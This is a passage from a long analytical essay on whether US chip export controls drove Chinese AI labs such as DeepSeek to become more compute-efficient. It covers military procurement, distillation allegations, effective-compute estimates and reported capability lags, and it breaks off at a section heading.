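Li Wei and colleagues at the National University of Defense Technology, who are interested in command systems, estimate that training DeepSeek's models takes about 40% less energy than training systems of GPT-4's class, with equal accuracy. This can only be a rough estimate, because OpenAI has not published how much energy GPT-4's training took. The researchers also recommend extra security measures, such as digital watermarks that help trace a model.

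According to Cheung and Lau, military researchers consider this kind of efficiency essential for running AI close to where troops collect the data. A unit whose communications are jammed cannot reach a distant data centre, so it needs a model that runs on its own equipment. But running a model there depends more on its size and the energy it needs to produce each answer, and lower energy use in training does not help.

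Wang Benkun and colleagues, at the same university's electronic warfare college, want DeepSeek to combine data from radar, satellites and drones so that commanders can change tactics sooner. Wang Pengfei and colleagues at the Army Artillery and Air Defense Academy are more doubtful and consider R1 too large for small unmanned vehicles. According to Cheung and Lau's summary, the team finds that the "more compact" V3 suits such vehicles better but reasons less well and sometimes assigns targets too aggressively. However, V3 and R1 are the same size, and neither would fit on a small drone. Wang Pengfei's team may have meant one of the much smaller models that DeepSeek released with R1, or the summary may be wrong.

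Cheung and Lau also say that PLA researchers credit DeepSeek with making advanced reasoning possible on Huawei's weaker processors, and see this as reducing dependence on Western suppliers. Cheung and Lau cite no particular paper for this, so it is unclear how many PLA researchers hold that view.

As Cheung and Lau describe them, none of the three papers takes a position on scaling. The papers are about what a finished model can do in the field, not how much compute China needs to train the next one or whether larger models will lead to AGI. Wang Pengfei's paper discusses embodied AI, but as a way to control unmanned weapons. Military strategists may discuss scaling elsewhere, and three papers are too few to show what the PLA as a whole thinks.

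### What the armed forces try to buy

Procurement notices show what military units ask for, but not why. Cheung and Lau found dozens over six months that explicitly called for tools based on DeepSeek's models, a small number on a platform that posts about 25,000 notices a day. Private companies won most of the contracts. One of the biggest went to Shanxi 100 Trust, which builds its computers mainly around Huawei's processors and advertises their Chinese components.

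Cheung told Reuters that the military was moving towards Chinese chips. Reuters could not confirm this, but its review of notices and patents found that organisations linked to the PLA wanted and used Huawei chips (Taipei Times, 2025). This would be a change from the purchasing described in an older CSET study, which identified 97 AI chips in PLA purchase records. American companies had designed nearly all of them, and the study found no orders for high-end Chinese chips.

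Even so, military units have kept seeking Nvidia chips. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military has been acquiring Nvidia chips even post Washington export controls* describes an analysis of 3,800 procurement records on advanced chips and computing from 2019 to 2025. In about 500 of them, PLA units sought Nvidia processors. McFaul and Bresnick, in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, report hundreds of requests for advanced American-designed hardware between 2023 and 2026. They argue for tighter controls but concede that many procurement notices require Chinese technology and that the notices do not show how widely the PLA uses American chips.

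Most of the requests McFaul and Bresnick describe are for using models that civilian companies have already trained. In August 2025 one unit wanted a DeepSeek system to translate, write documents and analyse flight paths. Another request was for one that could control a group of unmanned vehicles. In May 2025 a PLA laboratory requested 16 H100s for research with two fairly small models, DeepSeek-70B and Alibaba's Qwen-32B.

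Sixteen H100s are plenty for running a model with 70 billion parameters, but by the 6ND rule they would need about 31 years to train one from scratch on 15 trillion tokens. As far as McFaul and Bresnick know, commercial laboratories, not the government, develop China's most capable models. If so, the chip shortage affects the PLA mainly by limiting the quality of the models those laboratories can train.

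## Did the chip shortage cause the efficiency gains?

The claim that scarcity made Chinese AI efficient implies that if the United States had never restricted chip sales, Chinese laboratories would have found fewer ways to save compute, or found them later. The timing of the gains can't prove this, because American laboratories, which faced no such restrictions, also learned to use compute more efficiently in those years.

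Analysts at Brookings, a Washington think tank, blame the chip shortage at Chinese start-ups on limited capital as well as export controls. A company that cannot afford more chips has much the same reason to economise as one barred from buying them.

There is good evidence that the controls shaped particular methods. The evidence that they made Chinese laboratories more efficient overall is much weaker.

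### Methods that fit restricted chips

The H800's slow links clearly affected the design of DeepSeek's V3. Its engineers set aside part of each chip to move data, a choice they attribute to the hardware in their paper. A laboratory with full-speed H100s would have had less reason to do this.

But this work mostly made up for the limits that export controls had placed on the chips. V3's chips ran at a normal share of their peak speed, so an American company could have had the same result on better chips with less trouble. V3's large efficiency advantage over Meta's Llama came mainly from its mixture of experts, a type of design that Google researchers had published for language models in 2017, five years before the first controls.

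Other savings are useful to anyone who pays for chips. The shortage made them more valuable to Chinese companies, but those companies would probably have wanted them anyway. Latent attention lets one chip serve more users, and 8-bit arithmetic also speeds up training on an unrestricted H100. The Muon optimizer came from outside China, and Moonshot adopted it partly because good training text was becoming scarce.

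Brendan Burke, an analyst at the research firm Futurum, credits the shortage with more efficient attention methods. In an interview reported in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026), he says that Chinese labs found these methods because they had less compute, while American labs at first used more compute to run an inefficient technique. Outsiders can't easily check this comparison because the leading American companies keep their designs secret. OpenAI researchers had also published a form of sparse attention, the basic idea, in 2019. The shortage may have done more to get such ideas into large working models than to produce them.

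Liang Wenfeng's clearest statement about the effects of the shortage is about software. In the leaked transcript of his May 2026 investor meeting, which the financial site Gelonghui reposted, he says it would be hard for Chinese chips to replace Nvidia's if DeepSeek could buy Nvidia's freely, but because it can't, everyone has to make Chinese chips work. DeepSeek is therefore moving its low-level programs to a language called TileLang, which makes them easier to adapt to Huawei's processors. Liang says the programs run 1% to 2% slower as a result, which he considers acceptable. In this case, the shortage led engineers to give up a little efficiency for independence from Nvidia.

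### Did American companies have less reason to economise?

Liang told the investors that China had a structural cost advantage because American companies had no need to cut costs, "so they do not develop this ability". In the Gelonghui transcript, he adds that a large company can solve its problems by adding resources, whereas DeepSeek puts cost efficiency first. His explanation is plausible, because a company that can always buy more chips may put off difficult engineering. But Liang was speaking as a competitor and had no inside knowledge of how American laboratories work.

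His other argument, which 李 and 温 also report, was that a cheaper service brings in less money. Lower prices can have that effect, but a company that halves its costs and keeps its price earns more. In a February 2025 analysis cited by ChinaTalk, DeepSeek reported that R1's paid service earned $562,027 on an average day at a profit margin of 545%. Companies have reason to seek such a margin even without export controls.

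American companies run short of chips too. Azeem Azhar and Hannah Petrovic, whose report on 14 Chinese laboratories appeared in Huxiu, write that Microsoft and Anthropic have both said a lack of compute cost them considerable revenue. A company that has to turn customers away has a strong reason to serve more of them with the chips it owns.

Azhar and Petrovic nevertheless think scarcity caused the efficiency gains. They spent a week in China and dozens of hours in discussion with researchers, founders and product managers. The laboratories reminded them of Toyota, which had to build cars when steel was expensive and capital scarce, and ended up with costs that American carmakers could not match.

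Azhar and Petrovic conclude that the Chinese laboratories got four to seven times as much out of each unit of compute as the scaling law predicts. At the end of 2025 the laboratories' compute was about two years behind, so by the scaling law their models should have lagged by at least as much, but they lagged by only six to eight months.

This calculation measures a difference without identifying its cause. It counts as efficiency anything that makes a model score better than its compute would predict, including copied methods, training on another model's answers, and inflated benchmark scores. Some difference would appear even if Chinese methods were no better than American ones, because a laboratory with 2023 levels of compute can still use 2025 methods. The visit also included no laboratories outside China that were equally short of chips, for comparison.

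Azhar and Petrovic first cite competition to explain the efficiency gains. Chinese engineers call it *juǎn*, literally "curling inward", meaning a contest in which everyone has to work harder just to keep their position. Industrial policy also encourages cities to compete, so beating Shanghai or Hangzhou can matter more to a laboratory than catching up with San Francisco. Azhar and Petrovic also credit openness, since most of the laboratories publish their methods and researchers carry know-how from one to another.

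Competition and openness don't depend on export controls, though a shortage may strengthen both. The main exception to this openness is ByteDance, which has far more money and computing power than the other laboratories. Perhaps poorer laboratories share because they can't afford to discover everything themselves, but ByteDance also has the most to lose from sharing.

### The 10,000 chips DeepSeek's parent already had

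DeepSeek's parent, High-Flyer, built its chip stock before the controls. Its first supercomputer, Firefly I, cost about 200 million yuan and had 1,100 graphics processors. In 2021 High-Flyer invested 1 billion yuan in Firefly II, which had about 10,000 of Nvidia's A100s, the generation before the H100. These figures come from *The Madness of High-Flyer* (于, 2023), an interview in which Liang says the company bought the chips mainly out of curiosity. He says that a few cards would have been enough for trading, and that GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had shown that AI would need a lot of compute.

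A World Economic Forum article (2025) instead describes High-Flyer and several other Chinese companies as stockpiling A100s "preemptively". It adds that the search for better model designs became more urgent once the limits on compute took hold. Liang said nothing in 2023 about having foreseen the controls, but the stockpile had the same effect either way.

Ten thousand A100s have about as much computing power as 3,200 H100s. At 40% of their peak speed, the A100s could in theory have done V3's main training in about a month. In practice it would have been harder, since the A100 has no circuits for the 8-bit arithmetic DeepSeek used, and High-Flyer had other uses for its chips. Still, the comparison suggests that the group had enough compute for a model of V3's size despite the controls, which did more to restrict what it could train next.

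Only a handful of other Chinese companies had as many chips as DeepSeek. If scarcity alone produced efficiency, the leaders should have been laboratories with far fewer chips.

DeepSeek's chips also gave its researchers room to experiment. Liang said in 2023 that innovation is "expensive and inefficient, and sometimes comes with waste". In the 2024 interview, he told 于 that anyone at DeepSeek with an idea could take chips from the training cluster without asking for approval. DeepSeek developed latent attention, which a laboratory that had to ration every experiment might never have finished.

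Efficiency may improve most when a company has enough chips to experiment but too few to solve every problem by scaling. Liang makes a similar argument about company size in the Gelonghui transcript. He thinks very small start-ups lack the strength to bring down the cost of running a model and big companies are hard to organise for the task, which leaves a "sweet point" for a company of DeepSeek's size. This theory is reasonable, but it does not imply that taking away more chips produces more efficiency.

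### Low prices as a goal and a weapon

Liang wanted cheap AI before DeepSeek had released a large language model. In May 2023 he said he hoped that even a small app could use large models at low cost. Three years later he told investors that DeepSeek had cut one model's price by three quarters and that employees had cheered in the company's group chat. But he also says that models have to be affordable especially because compute is scarce in China, so his account does not separate his wish for cheap AI from his response to the shortage.

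Competition gave companies another reason to become more efficient. Zhipu cut its prices five days after DeepSeek released its cheap V2 model in May 2024. ByteDance was the first to match DeepSeek's price with a flagship model, according to DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, and Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent followed. The price war cannot explain latent attention, because V2 already used it when the model's low cost started the war. But the war put pressure on every company to reduce costs afterwards.

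Liang was surprised that the big companies followed, because their models cost much more to run than his. In 2026 he still thought Alibaba's and Tencent's costs were probably several times DeepSeek's. If he is right, the controls can't be the whole explanation, since all these companies face the same rules. The big companies had more chips, so they may have felt less pressure to be efficient. They also had income from other businesses to pay for expensive models, and a different idea of what AI was for.

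Low costs also matter more to DeepSeek because it releases its models openly, so any company with suitable hardware can run them and sell the service. To earn money from the models, DeepSeek has to run them more cheaply than those companies can. Liang says DeepSeek sets its prices to recover the cost of its equipment in about ten months, and that other hosts can't make a profit at those prices.

### Do laboratories with more chips innovate more?

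More chips may lead to more discoveries, including ones that save compute. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines this by comparing laboratories with plenty of compute to those with little. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu combined.

Epoch AI accepts that a shortage can encourage invention. A lab with few chips may gamble on an unusual method that would save a lot of compute. A failed training run costs a leading American company many times as much, so it may prefer a proven method.

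However, laboratories have to test unusual methods, and most of the compute they buy goes into experiments. Even MiniMax and Zhipu spend much more on experiments than on final training runs. Some methods also bring greater savings in larger models, so small laboratories gain less from them. Richer companies can also pay for more talent. Junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, and still earn about twice as much after adjusting for living costs.

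Epoch AI thinks this is why many of the most important innovations came from companies rich in compute. Its examples are modern language models, scaling laws and reasoning models, all developed at Google or OpenAI. This is decent evidence that scarcity is not the main source of progress in AI. But the examples are mostly discoveries that made large models worth building, and DeepSeek would compare better on a list of ways to save memory. Some of these companies are also rich in compute because their innovations attracted money.

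Shortages may also slow a whole industry without holding back its best model. ChinaTalk's *Chinese AI Will Match America's*, which shares part of its text with the RAND commentary on Chinese models, compares compute to factory equipment. A manufacturer with few production lines can still build one flagship product, but it has higher costs and less capacity to try new ones. According to the article, the controls have "substantially slowed" China's progress in AI and semiconductors.

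Scarcity could therefore both help and hinder the search for efficiency gains. Suppose a laboratory with plenty of chips tests 20 ideas for saving compute each year, and 4 of them work. A laboratory with few chips tests only 8, but chooses them so carefully that 4 work. The shortage has changed how the second laboratory does research, but not how many savings it finds. If it could test only 4 ideas, all of them would have to work for it to match the first laboratory.

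American companies have found large savings without export controls. Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of AI capabilities in recent years. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, disclosed on the same day that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations each to train, many of them far fewer. Some of these were the most capable models of their time, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) ("Anthropic makes a rare disclosure of its loss curves").

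That limit is only about ten times what DeepSeek used for V4-Pro. McCandlish credits better algorithms with much of the recent improvement and says they let a model perform better with the same compute or less, according to 自由時報's *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* ("AI doesn't have to pile up chips to get stronger") (2026).

Efficiency gains on this scale don't require export controls, though Chinese laboratories might have found fewer of them if they had been able to buy chips freely. Anthropic is an imperfect comparison because it also says it needs more chips. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

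Astral Codex Ten's blog post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* finds no strong evidence in DeepSeek's models or Kimi K2 that China uses compute more efficiently than the United States, and argues that most advances in one country soon reach the other. If this is right, the controls did not give China an efficiency advantage, though they may have influenced what it contributed to worldwide progress.

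### How much did Chinese models learn from American ones?

Some apparent efficiency may come from distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The new model's training budget does not include the compute that the stronger model's developer used to produce those outputs.

On 8 September 2026 the FBI and two other US security agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and four other Chinese companies of extracting "capabilities worth billions" from American models since 2024. They also said this extraction had let DeepSeek understate V3's training cost. China's foreign ministry called the accusations "groundless" and attributed the country's progress to scientific and technological self-reliance, according to Osmonbekov.

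Osmonbekov treats distillation as one potential explanation for the narrow gap between Chinese and American models, alongside the compute-saving methods that analysts such as Burke describe. The two explanations are compatible, since a laboratory can train a model on another model's answers and also invent such methods.

Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* rejects the idea that most Chinese advances come from distillation or theft. It points out that researchers in China publish more than 40% of the world's AI papers and that about half of all AI researchers were born and educated there. It adds that most or all laboratories distil their own models and each other's. These facts make it likely that Chinese laboratories can do original work, but they do not show how much a particular model learned from an American one.

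DeepSeek showed what distillation can transfer by training several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on R1's answers. Epoch AI compares the results, given here as percentages. AIME and MATH test competition mathematics, and GPQA tests graduate-level science.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| Distilled Qwen 32B | 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
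| Distilled Qwen 14B | 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| Distilled Qwen 7B | 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Distilled Qwen 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |

The 32-billion-parameter student model came fairly close to R1, and even the smallest kept most of R1's MATH score. The smaller students did much worse on the harder tests.

This transfer took only about 4 billion tokens. By the 6ND rule, training the largest student on one pass over them takes about 8 × 10^20 operations, or roughly a four-thousandth of V3's main training. But Alibaba had already trained the student on 18 trillion tokens, which by the same rule took about 3.5 × 10^24 operations, slightly more than V3. Distillation added reasoning with little extra compute, but it required a good model that had already been through full-scale training.

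Larger collections of answers could transfer more. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens, 25 times as many as the R1 experiment needed. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI thinks this much data could noticeably improve the later stages of training.

Epoch AI guesses that distillation can reduce the compute needed several-fold over a broad range of tasks, and by more if a developer cares about only a few, though it considers the evidence patchy. Distilled models may do better on the tests their developers had in mind than in general use, and they tend to be weak at recalling facts. Reasoning across many kinds of task usually requires large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts. American companies can limit what others learn by keeping their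 best models private.

Distillation also can't explain all of the Chinese efficiency gains. It can raise a model's score without more training compute, but it doesn't reduce the memory each token takes up or the operations a given design needs. Latent attention makes the stored vectors smaller regardless of what text the model learned from, and outsiders can check this in the released models. Muon's advantage appeared in experiments that compared it with the usual optimiser. The US agencies' accusation, if true, would weaken claims about how much capability Chinese laboratories get from their compute, but not the evidence for these technical savings.

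The shortage may have encouraged distillation, since a laboratory that lacks the chips to train a frontier model has more to gain from training on the outputs of one. Some of the efficiency gains that scarcity caused would then depend on compute that American companies had already used to train their models. But laboratories also distil for other reasons. OpenAI, for example, does it to make smaller versions of its own models.

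### Which comparison would identify the cause?

The most useful comparison would be with laboratories outside China that have equally little compute but can buy any chip they can afford. France's Mistral and the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle are candidates. If they were just as efficient, small budgets or the worldwide spread of good methods might be enough to explain the Chinese results without the controls. If Chinese laboratories were more efficient, the controls would be one possible reason, along with fierce competition and China's large supply of engineers.

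One American result suggests that efficiency gains don't require export controls. According to Epoch AI, the Allen Institute's Olmo 3 did better on several tests than the best open models of its size while using a sixth as many training tokens. However, its developers used distillation too, and one model isn't enough to settle the question.

A stronger study would follow both groups from before the October 2022 controls and compare their progress:

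effect = (C_after − C_before) − (O_after − O_before)

Here C and O are the logarithms of efficiency for Chinese laboratories and for similar laboratories elsewhere, so differences correspond to ratios. If Chinese laboratories had become eight times as efficient and the others four times, the estimated effect of the controls would be a factor of two. This assumes that both groups would have improved at the same rate without the controls.

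That assumption is doubtful. ChatGPT appeared less than two months after the first controls, and the boom it set off may have affected China differently from other countries. DeepSeek has no record from before the controls, because High-Flyer announced the company only in 2023. A study could use older laboratories, but it would then leave out DeepSeek, which started the argument.

Pretraining loss, a model's prediction error before reinforcement learning, would be a cleaner measure of efficiency gains than benchmark scores, which would mix the effects of better methods with those of distillation. This would be especially true if every laboratory tested its models on the same text and reported the number of training operations. Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve in December 2026, in response to one that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had published in November. Researchers would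 need comparable figures from Chinese laboratories and from small ones elsewhere.

Changes in chip supply offer another test. If a shortage drives efficiency, ByteDance and Tencent, the first companies that China allowed to receive H200s, should now put less effort into saving compute than competitors still waiting for chips. If they keep saving compute, the result will be harder to interpret, because they may have formed the habit during the shortage and kept it, as Toyota did, or they may have had other reasons all along.

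## Can efficiency make up for the missing chips?

Whatever their cause, efficiency gains can replace some of the missing chips. In his 2025 congressional testimony, Gregory Allen of CSIS saw some merit in the claim that DeepSeek's efficiency shows the controls failed to restrain China, but he rejected the claim that it proves nobody needs huge numbers of advanced chips.

Forecasters combine chips and efficiency in a measure called effective compute:

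effective compute = compute × algorithmic efficiency

Algorithmic efficiency is the capability a laboratory gets from each unit of compute, so doubling it should have the same effect as doubling the number of chips. *GATE* (2025), a model of the economics of AI automation, uses this measure but calls it a simplification. For example, a single number for efficiency doesn't reflect that some methods save more compute in large models than in small ones.

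### From chips to months

Suppose an American laboratory has 100 units of compute and a Chinese competitor has 5, the one-twentieth that DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng reportedly gave for his company. If the Chinese laboratory is four to seven times as efficient, the range in Azhar and Petrovic's report on Chinese laboratories, its effective compute is 20 to 35 units. Efficiency then makes up for much of the shortage, but the American laboratory still has about three to five times as much effective compute.

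How many months that is worth depends on how fast the best models improve. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on one scale. The original GPT-4 scores 1.60 on it and GPT-5 scores 2.65. The best models have gained about 0.55 a year. The researchers also estimated how much of a gain comes from compute alone:

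C = k ln F + b

C is a model's capability, F is the number of training operations, and b is the quality of the methods. The constant k, about 0.168, measures how much extra compute helps if the methods stay the same. By this formula, a lab with a fifth of its rival's effective compute scores 0.168 × ln 5 = 0.27 lower. The best models gain that much in about six months, so the lab is about six months behind. With 35% of its rival's effective compute, it would be about four months behind.

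The same figures imply that the effective compute behind the best models grows about 26-fold a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that training compute grows about fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency two- to sixfold, for a combined growth of 10- to 30-fold. The table shows the delay in months at 26-fold growth. At 10-fold growth, every delay would be about 40% longer.

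| Share of the rival's compute | Same efficiency | Four times as efficient | Seven times as efficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-eighth | 7.6 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| One-twentieth | 11.0 | 5.9 | 3.8 |
| One-hundredth | 16.9 | 11.8 | 9.7 |

Even a laboratory with a twentieth of the compute and no efficiency advantage would be only about eleven months behind, provided it used current methods, because each halving of effective compute adds about two and a half months to the lag. That is still a large gap, since eleven months of progress is nearly half the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

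The estimates of k come from just three families of Meta's Llama models and range from 0.12 to 0.20, so the six-month delay could be four to seven months. Ho and colleagues are much less certain about how fast efficiency alone grows. Their central estimate is sixfold a year, but the range is from no improvement to fiftyfold.

A laboratory's gap in capability can also grow while its lag in months stays the same. Ho and colleagues found that progress roughly doubled in speed around April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 a year on a capability scale. A Chinese laboratory that stayed eight months behind would have been about twice as far behind on that scale after the change.

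### Where the four-to-seven figure comes from

The worked example uses Azhar and Petrovic's figure for the efficiency advantage, which probably depends on the delay it seems to explain. In the version Huxiu published, they compare the lag of at least two years predicted by a scaling law with the observed lag of six to eight months.

These delays alone produce a range close to four to seven. If China had an eighth of American compute, and the United States had been at that level two years earlier, American compute grew about 2.8-fold a year (the square root of 8). Chinese models should then trail by 24 months. They trail by 8, so they have made up 16 months, which at that growth rate is a factor of 4. Azhar and Petrovic also estimate that Chinese laboratories' training compute matched the American level of mid-2023, which raises the expected delay to 30 months and the factor to 6.7.

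They may have calculated the multiplier differently. But if they derived it from the short delay, it cannot also explain that delay. The four to six months in the example would then be close to the observed lag partly because the calculation used that lag.

American methods keep improving too, so a fairer comparison is to take the observed lag of six to eight months and calculate how efficient Chinese laboratories must be, relative to American ones, to be no further behind than that.

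| Compute gap | If effective compute grows 26-fold a year | If it grows 10-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 8 to 1 | 0.9 to 1.6 times as efficient | 1.7 to 2.5 times |
| 20 to 1 | 2.3 to 3.9 times | 4.3 to 6.3 times |

The answer depends heavily on which computing gap is relevant. Azhar and Petrovic put the national gap at 8 to 1. EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026) cites a tracker that puts the US share of the world's AI computing at about 70% and China's at 10%, or 7 to 1. At those ratios, Chinese laboratories could have kept up as well as they did while being hardly more efficient than American ones. Liang puts the gap for DeepSeek at 20 to 1, which would require a real efficiency advantage.

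Training runs may differ by less than chip stocks do, since most of Anthropic's 2026 models took at most about ten times as many operations to train as DeepSeek's V4-Pro. A moderate advantage of perhaps two- or threefold fits most of these figures and would be worth about three or four months.

### Why efficiency may not be enough

A more efficient training or inference method narrows the compute gap between two laboratories only if the leader does not adopt it too. Epoch AI treats this as the deciding condition in its essay on laboratories with a tenth of the leaders' compute. If both laboratories adopt a method that halves the compute they need, both double their effective compute and the ratio stays the same. American companies can adopt the methods that Chinese laboratories publish and run them on more chips, while Chinese laboratories take longer to copy American methods because most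 are secret.

Copying still works, but it takes time. In an example from Epoch AI, a small academic team with little public information built a rival to AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months. The rival scored about 80% on a standard measure, compared with AlphaFold 2's 90%. Even a lab that knew every detail of a new model on the day of its release might need three months to train its own version, and the leader would keep improving meanwhile.

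Epoch AI considers distillation the most promising way to catch up because it helps lagging laboratories more than leading ones, but doubts that it could close a tenfold gap. Epoch AI concludes that efficiency probably cannot fully make up for a gap that large, although a breakthrough as big as reasoning models might.

Getting more work out of each chip has a limit as well. At the World AI Conference in July 2026, people from the industry estimated that buyers of AI servers effectively use less than 30% of the advertised computing power, according to TMTPost. Even full use, which is impossible in practice, would only slightly more than triple the output of a server running at 30%. Better algorithms have no such obvious limit, but laboratories need compute to find and test them.

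A shortage of compute for experiments can therefore widen the gap every year. If the richer laboratory becomes six times as efficient each year and the poorer one, which can run fewer experiments, only four times, the ratio of their effective compute grows by 50% a year, even if their chip stocks grow at the same rate. At the pace Ho and colleagues measured, that adds about a month and a half to the delay each year. Epoch AI expects AI to strengthen this effect, since a company with more chips can use more copies of its best models for its own research.

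America's stock of chips has also been growing faster than China's. The number of chips used to train a leading model rose from two in 2012 to hundreds of thousands in 2025, and ChinaTalk expects the controls to hurt China more if this continues, since China has to build larger clusters to make up for weaker chips. If the gap widens from eightfold to sixteenfold, for example, a Chinese laboratory needs a larger efficiency advantage than before just to stay the same number of months behind.

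The calculation in months also leaves out the compute needed to run a model once it is built. Reasoning models and agents use far more compute per task than chatbots did, and RAND points out that a country with less compute can still develop competitive models but lacks the economies of scale that let the United States deploy AI broadly. It also has less to offer foreign customers. Newer American hardware widens this gap. Azhar and Petrovic write that Nvidia's GB300 rack generates answers 30 times as fast as a comparable cluster of H100s from three years earlier and uses a twenty-fifth of the energy per answer.

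ChinaTalk's *Ban the H20* argues that the move towards inference helps China somewhat. Having its chips scattered seriously hinders China in large training runs but matters much less for answering users, and Chinese laboratories are good at efficient inference. The article therefore argues for tighter controls.

### Does China need to close the gap?

For many purposes, a model that is several months behind is good enough if it is cheap. In spring 2026, DeepSeek charged $0.43 per million input tokens for V4-Pro and $0.87 per million output tokens. Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which Azhar and Petrovic consider comparable in some respects, cost 11 times as much for input and 28 times as much for output. A company that wants to sort invoices or answer routine questions has little reason to pay the difference.

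Some observers think the Chinese market rewards this kind of model anyway. Fortune (2026) quotes a commentator who says China's AI problem "isn't chips or models or supply—it's demand". Companies buy AI partly to save on office work, which is cheaper in China, so companies there will pay less to automate it. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes most Chinese developers as competing over efficiency, adoption and the use of AI in physical products, and names Liang and Alibaba's chief executive Eddie Wu as exceptions who talk about AGI.

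Kyle Chan told a committee of the US House of Representatives in April 2026 that the United States would be well ahead if compute and reaching AGI were all that mattered. Alibaba planned to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. This reply therefore means conceding the race to AGI, which Liang wants to win. It shows that efficiency can replace chips for ordinary business use, but not that a laboratory can reach AGI with fewer chips.

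Followers can also use less compute to find out what works. Participants in Li Guangmi's closed-door meeting in January 2025 estimated that a follower needs about a tenth of the leader's compute. That happens to match a comparison by Epoch AI, which estimates that R1's training took about 4 × 10^24 operations and speculates that OpenAI needed ten times as many for o1. A tenfold saving would cancel most of the compute gap, but only for results that somebody else has already achieved. Astral Codex Ten describes this as a national strategy that some observers call "fast follow", in which China accepts weaker models for about ten years while it catches up in chipmaking.

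Analysts disagree about whether Chinese chips will arrive in time. In 2025 Epoch AI found that the memory speed of Chinese chips was improving fast enough that it could match foreign chips in the next generation, unless controls on high-bandwidth memory hindered it. The links between chips were much further behind. Nvidia's were over ten times as fast as the standard connection used with Huawei's Ascend 910C, although Huawei had developed its own replacement. Chris McGuire, who wrote a CFR analysis subtitled "Why Huawei Can't Catch Nvidia", thinks the United States should keep its controls.

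Production volume is the harder problem. A researcher cited by EconoTimes estimates that about a third of the computing power inside China comes from Chinese-made chips, another third from legal imports and the rest from smuggled chips, though the smuggled share is very uncertain. If American compute keeps growing 2.8-fold a year and China gets no more foreign chips, the stock of Chinese-made chips would have to grow more than sixfold in a year just to keep the ratio of American to Chinese compute from rising. The H200 purchases that both governments have approved reduce the growth needed.

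Tighter controls may speed up the effort. Experts cited in Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China's AI Labs* (2026) say the restrictions reduce access to chips in the short term but give Beijing more reason to develop its own. Nvidia's Jensen Huang made a similar argument in 2025, but his company earns money from selling chips to China.

### The delays of late 2026

The delays that several Chinese companies reported or expected in November 2026 are a first test of how far efficiency can go. Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, that month but did not, according to unnamed sources cited by The Business Times. It still hoped to finish training by the end of the year, but the new US rule on remote computing could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later.

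Moonshot normally releases a major model every six months, but it expects the interval to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all access to computing power abroad. Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* ("GLM-5.5 and Kimi K4 will probably come later"), works out that Kimi K4 would then not appear until mid-2027. The same article cites a report that Nvidia chips outside China were crucial to the development of Kimi K3, which Moonshot had presented as a triumph of efficiency. If that is right, K3 needed many chips abroad as well as better methods.

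Large companies have also slowed. Tencent said in November that its next-generation model would be late and that development would slow, according to EconoTimes. Alibaba expected its cloud business to grow more slowly over the coming year and return to its earlier pace in 2028. It also said it would train its next model on Chinese chips.

DeepSeek has limited non-paying users, which Lim describes as a way to preserve scarce computing power. It had to do this even though Wei Sun, an analyst at Counterpoint Research, thinks it may be better placed than Z.ai and Moonshot because of its efficient designs and its experience with Huawei's chips. DeepSeek's low prices probably contributed to the shortage by attracting more use. The rationing shows that efficiency did not free enough chips to meet demand, but it is weak evidence of how good DeepSeek's next model will be.

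These delays do not yet show up in estimates of the capability lag. The following figures for how far Chinese models trail American ones come from different dates and methods:

| Source of the estimate | Date | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, in public | Spring 2026 | 3 to 6 months |
| Azhar and Petrovic | Spring 2026 | 6 to 8 months |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (US government) | Spring 2026 | 8 months |
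| Liang, in the leaked investor transcript | May 2026 | Mostly 1 to 2 years |

DeepSeek's public estimate of the lag is much more flattering than what its founder, Liang, reportedly told investors. Part of the difference may arise because benchmarks overstate how well a model works in practice, or because Liang was thinking of unreleased American models. In April 2026, Epoch AI thought the lag had not changed much over time. In July, the month Moonshot released K3, Chow (2026) described it as narrowing in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*

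After the November rule, forecasts became gloomier. Ahmed (2026) warns of a lag of up to nine months in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. If this is the total lag, it is only slightly more than the US government's spring estimate. Sun expects the gap to widen over the next two years as American companies install more powerful Nvidia chips.

### The chip rule and the distillation crackdown

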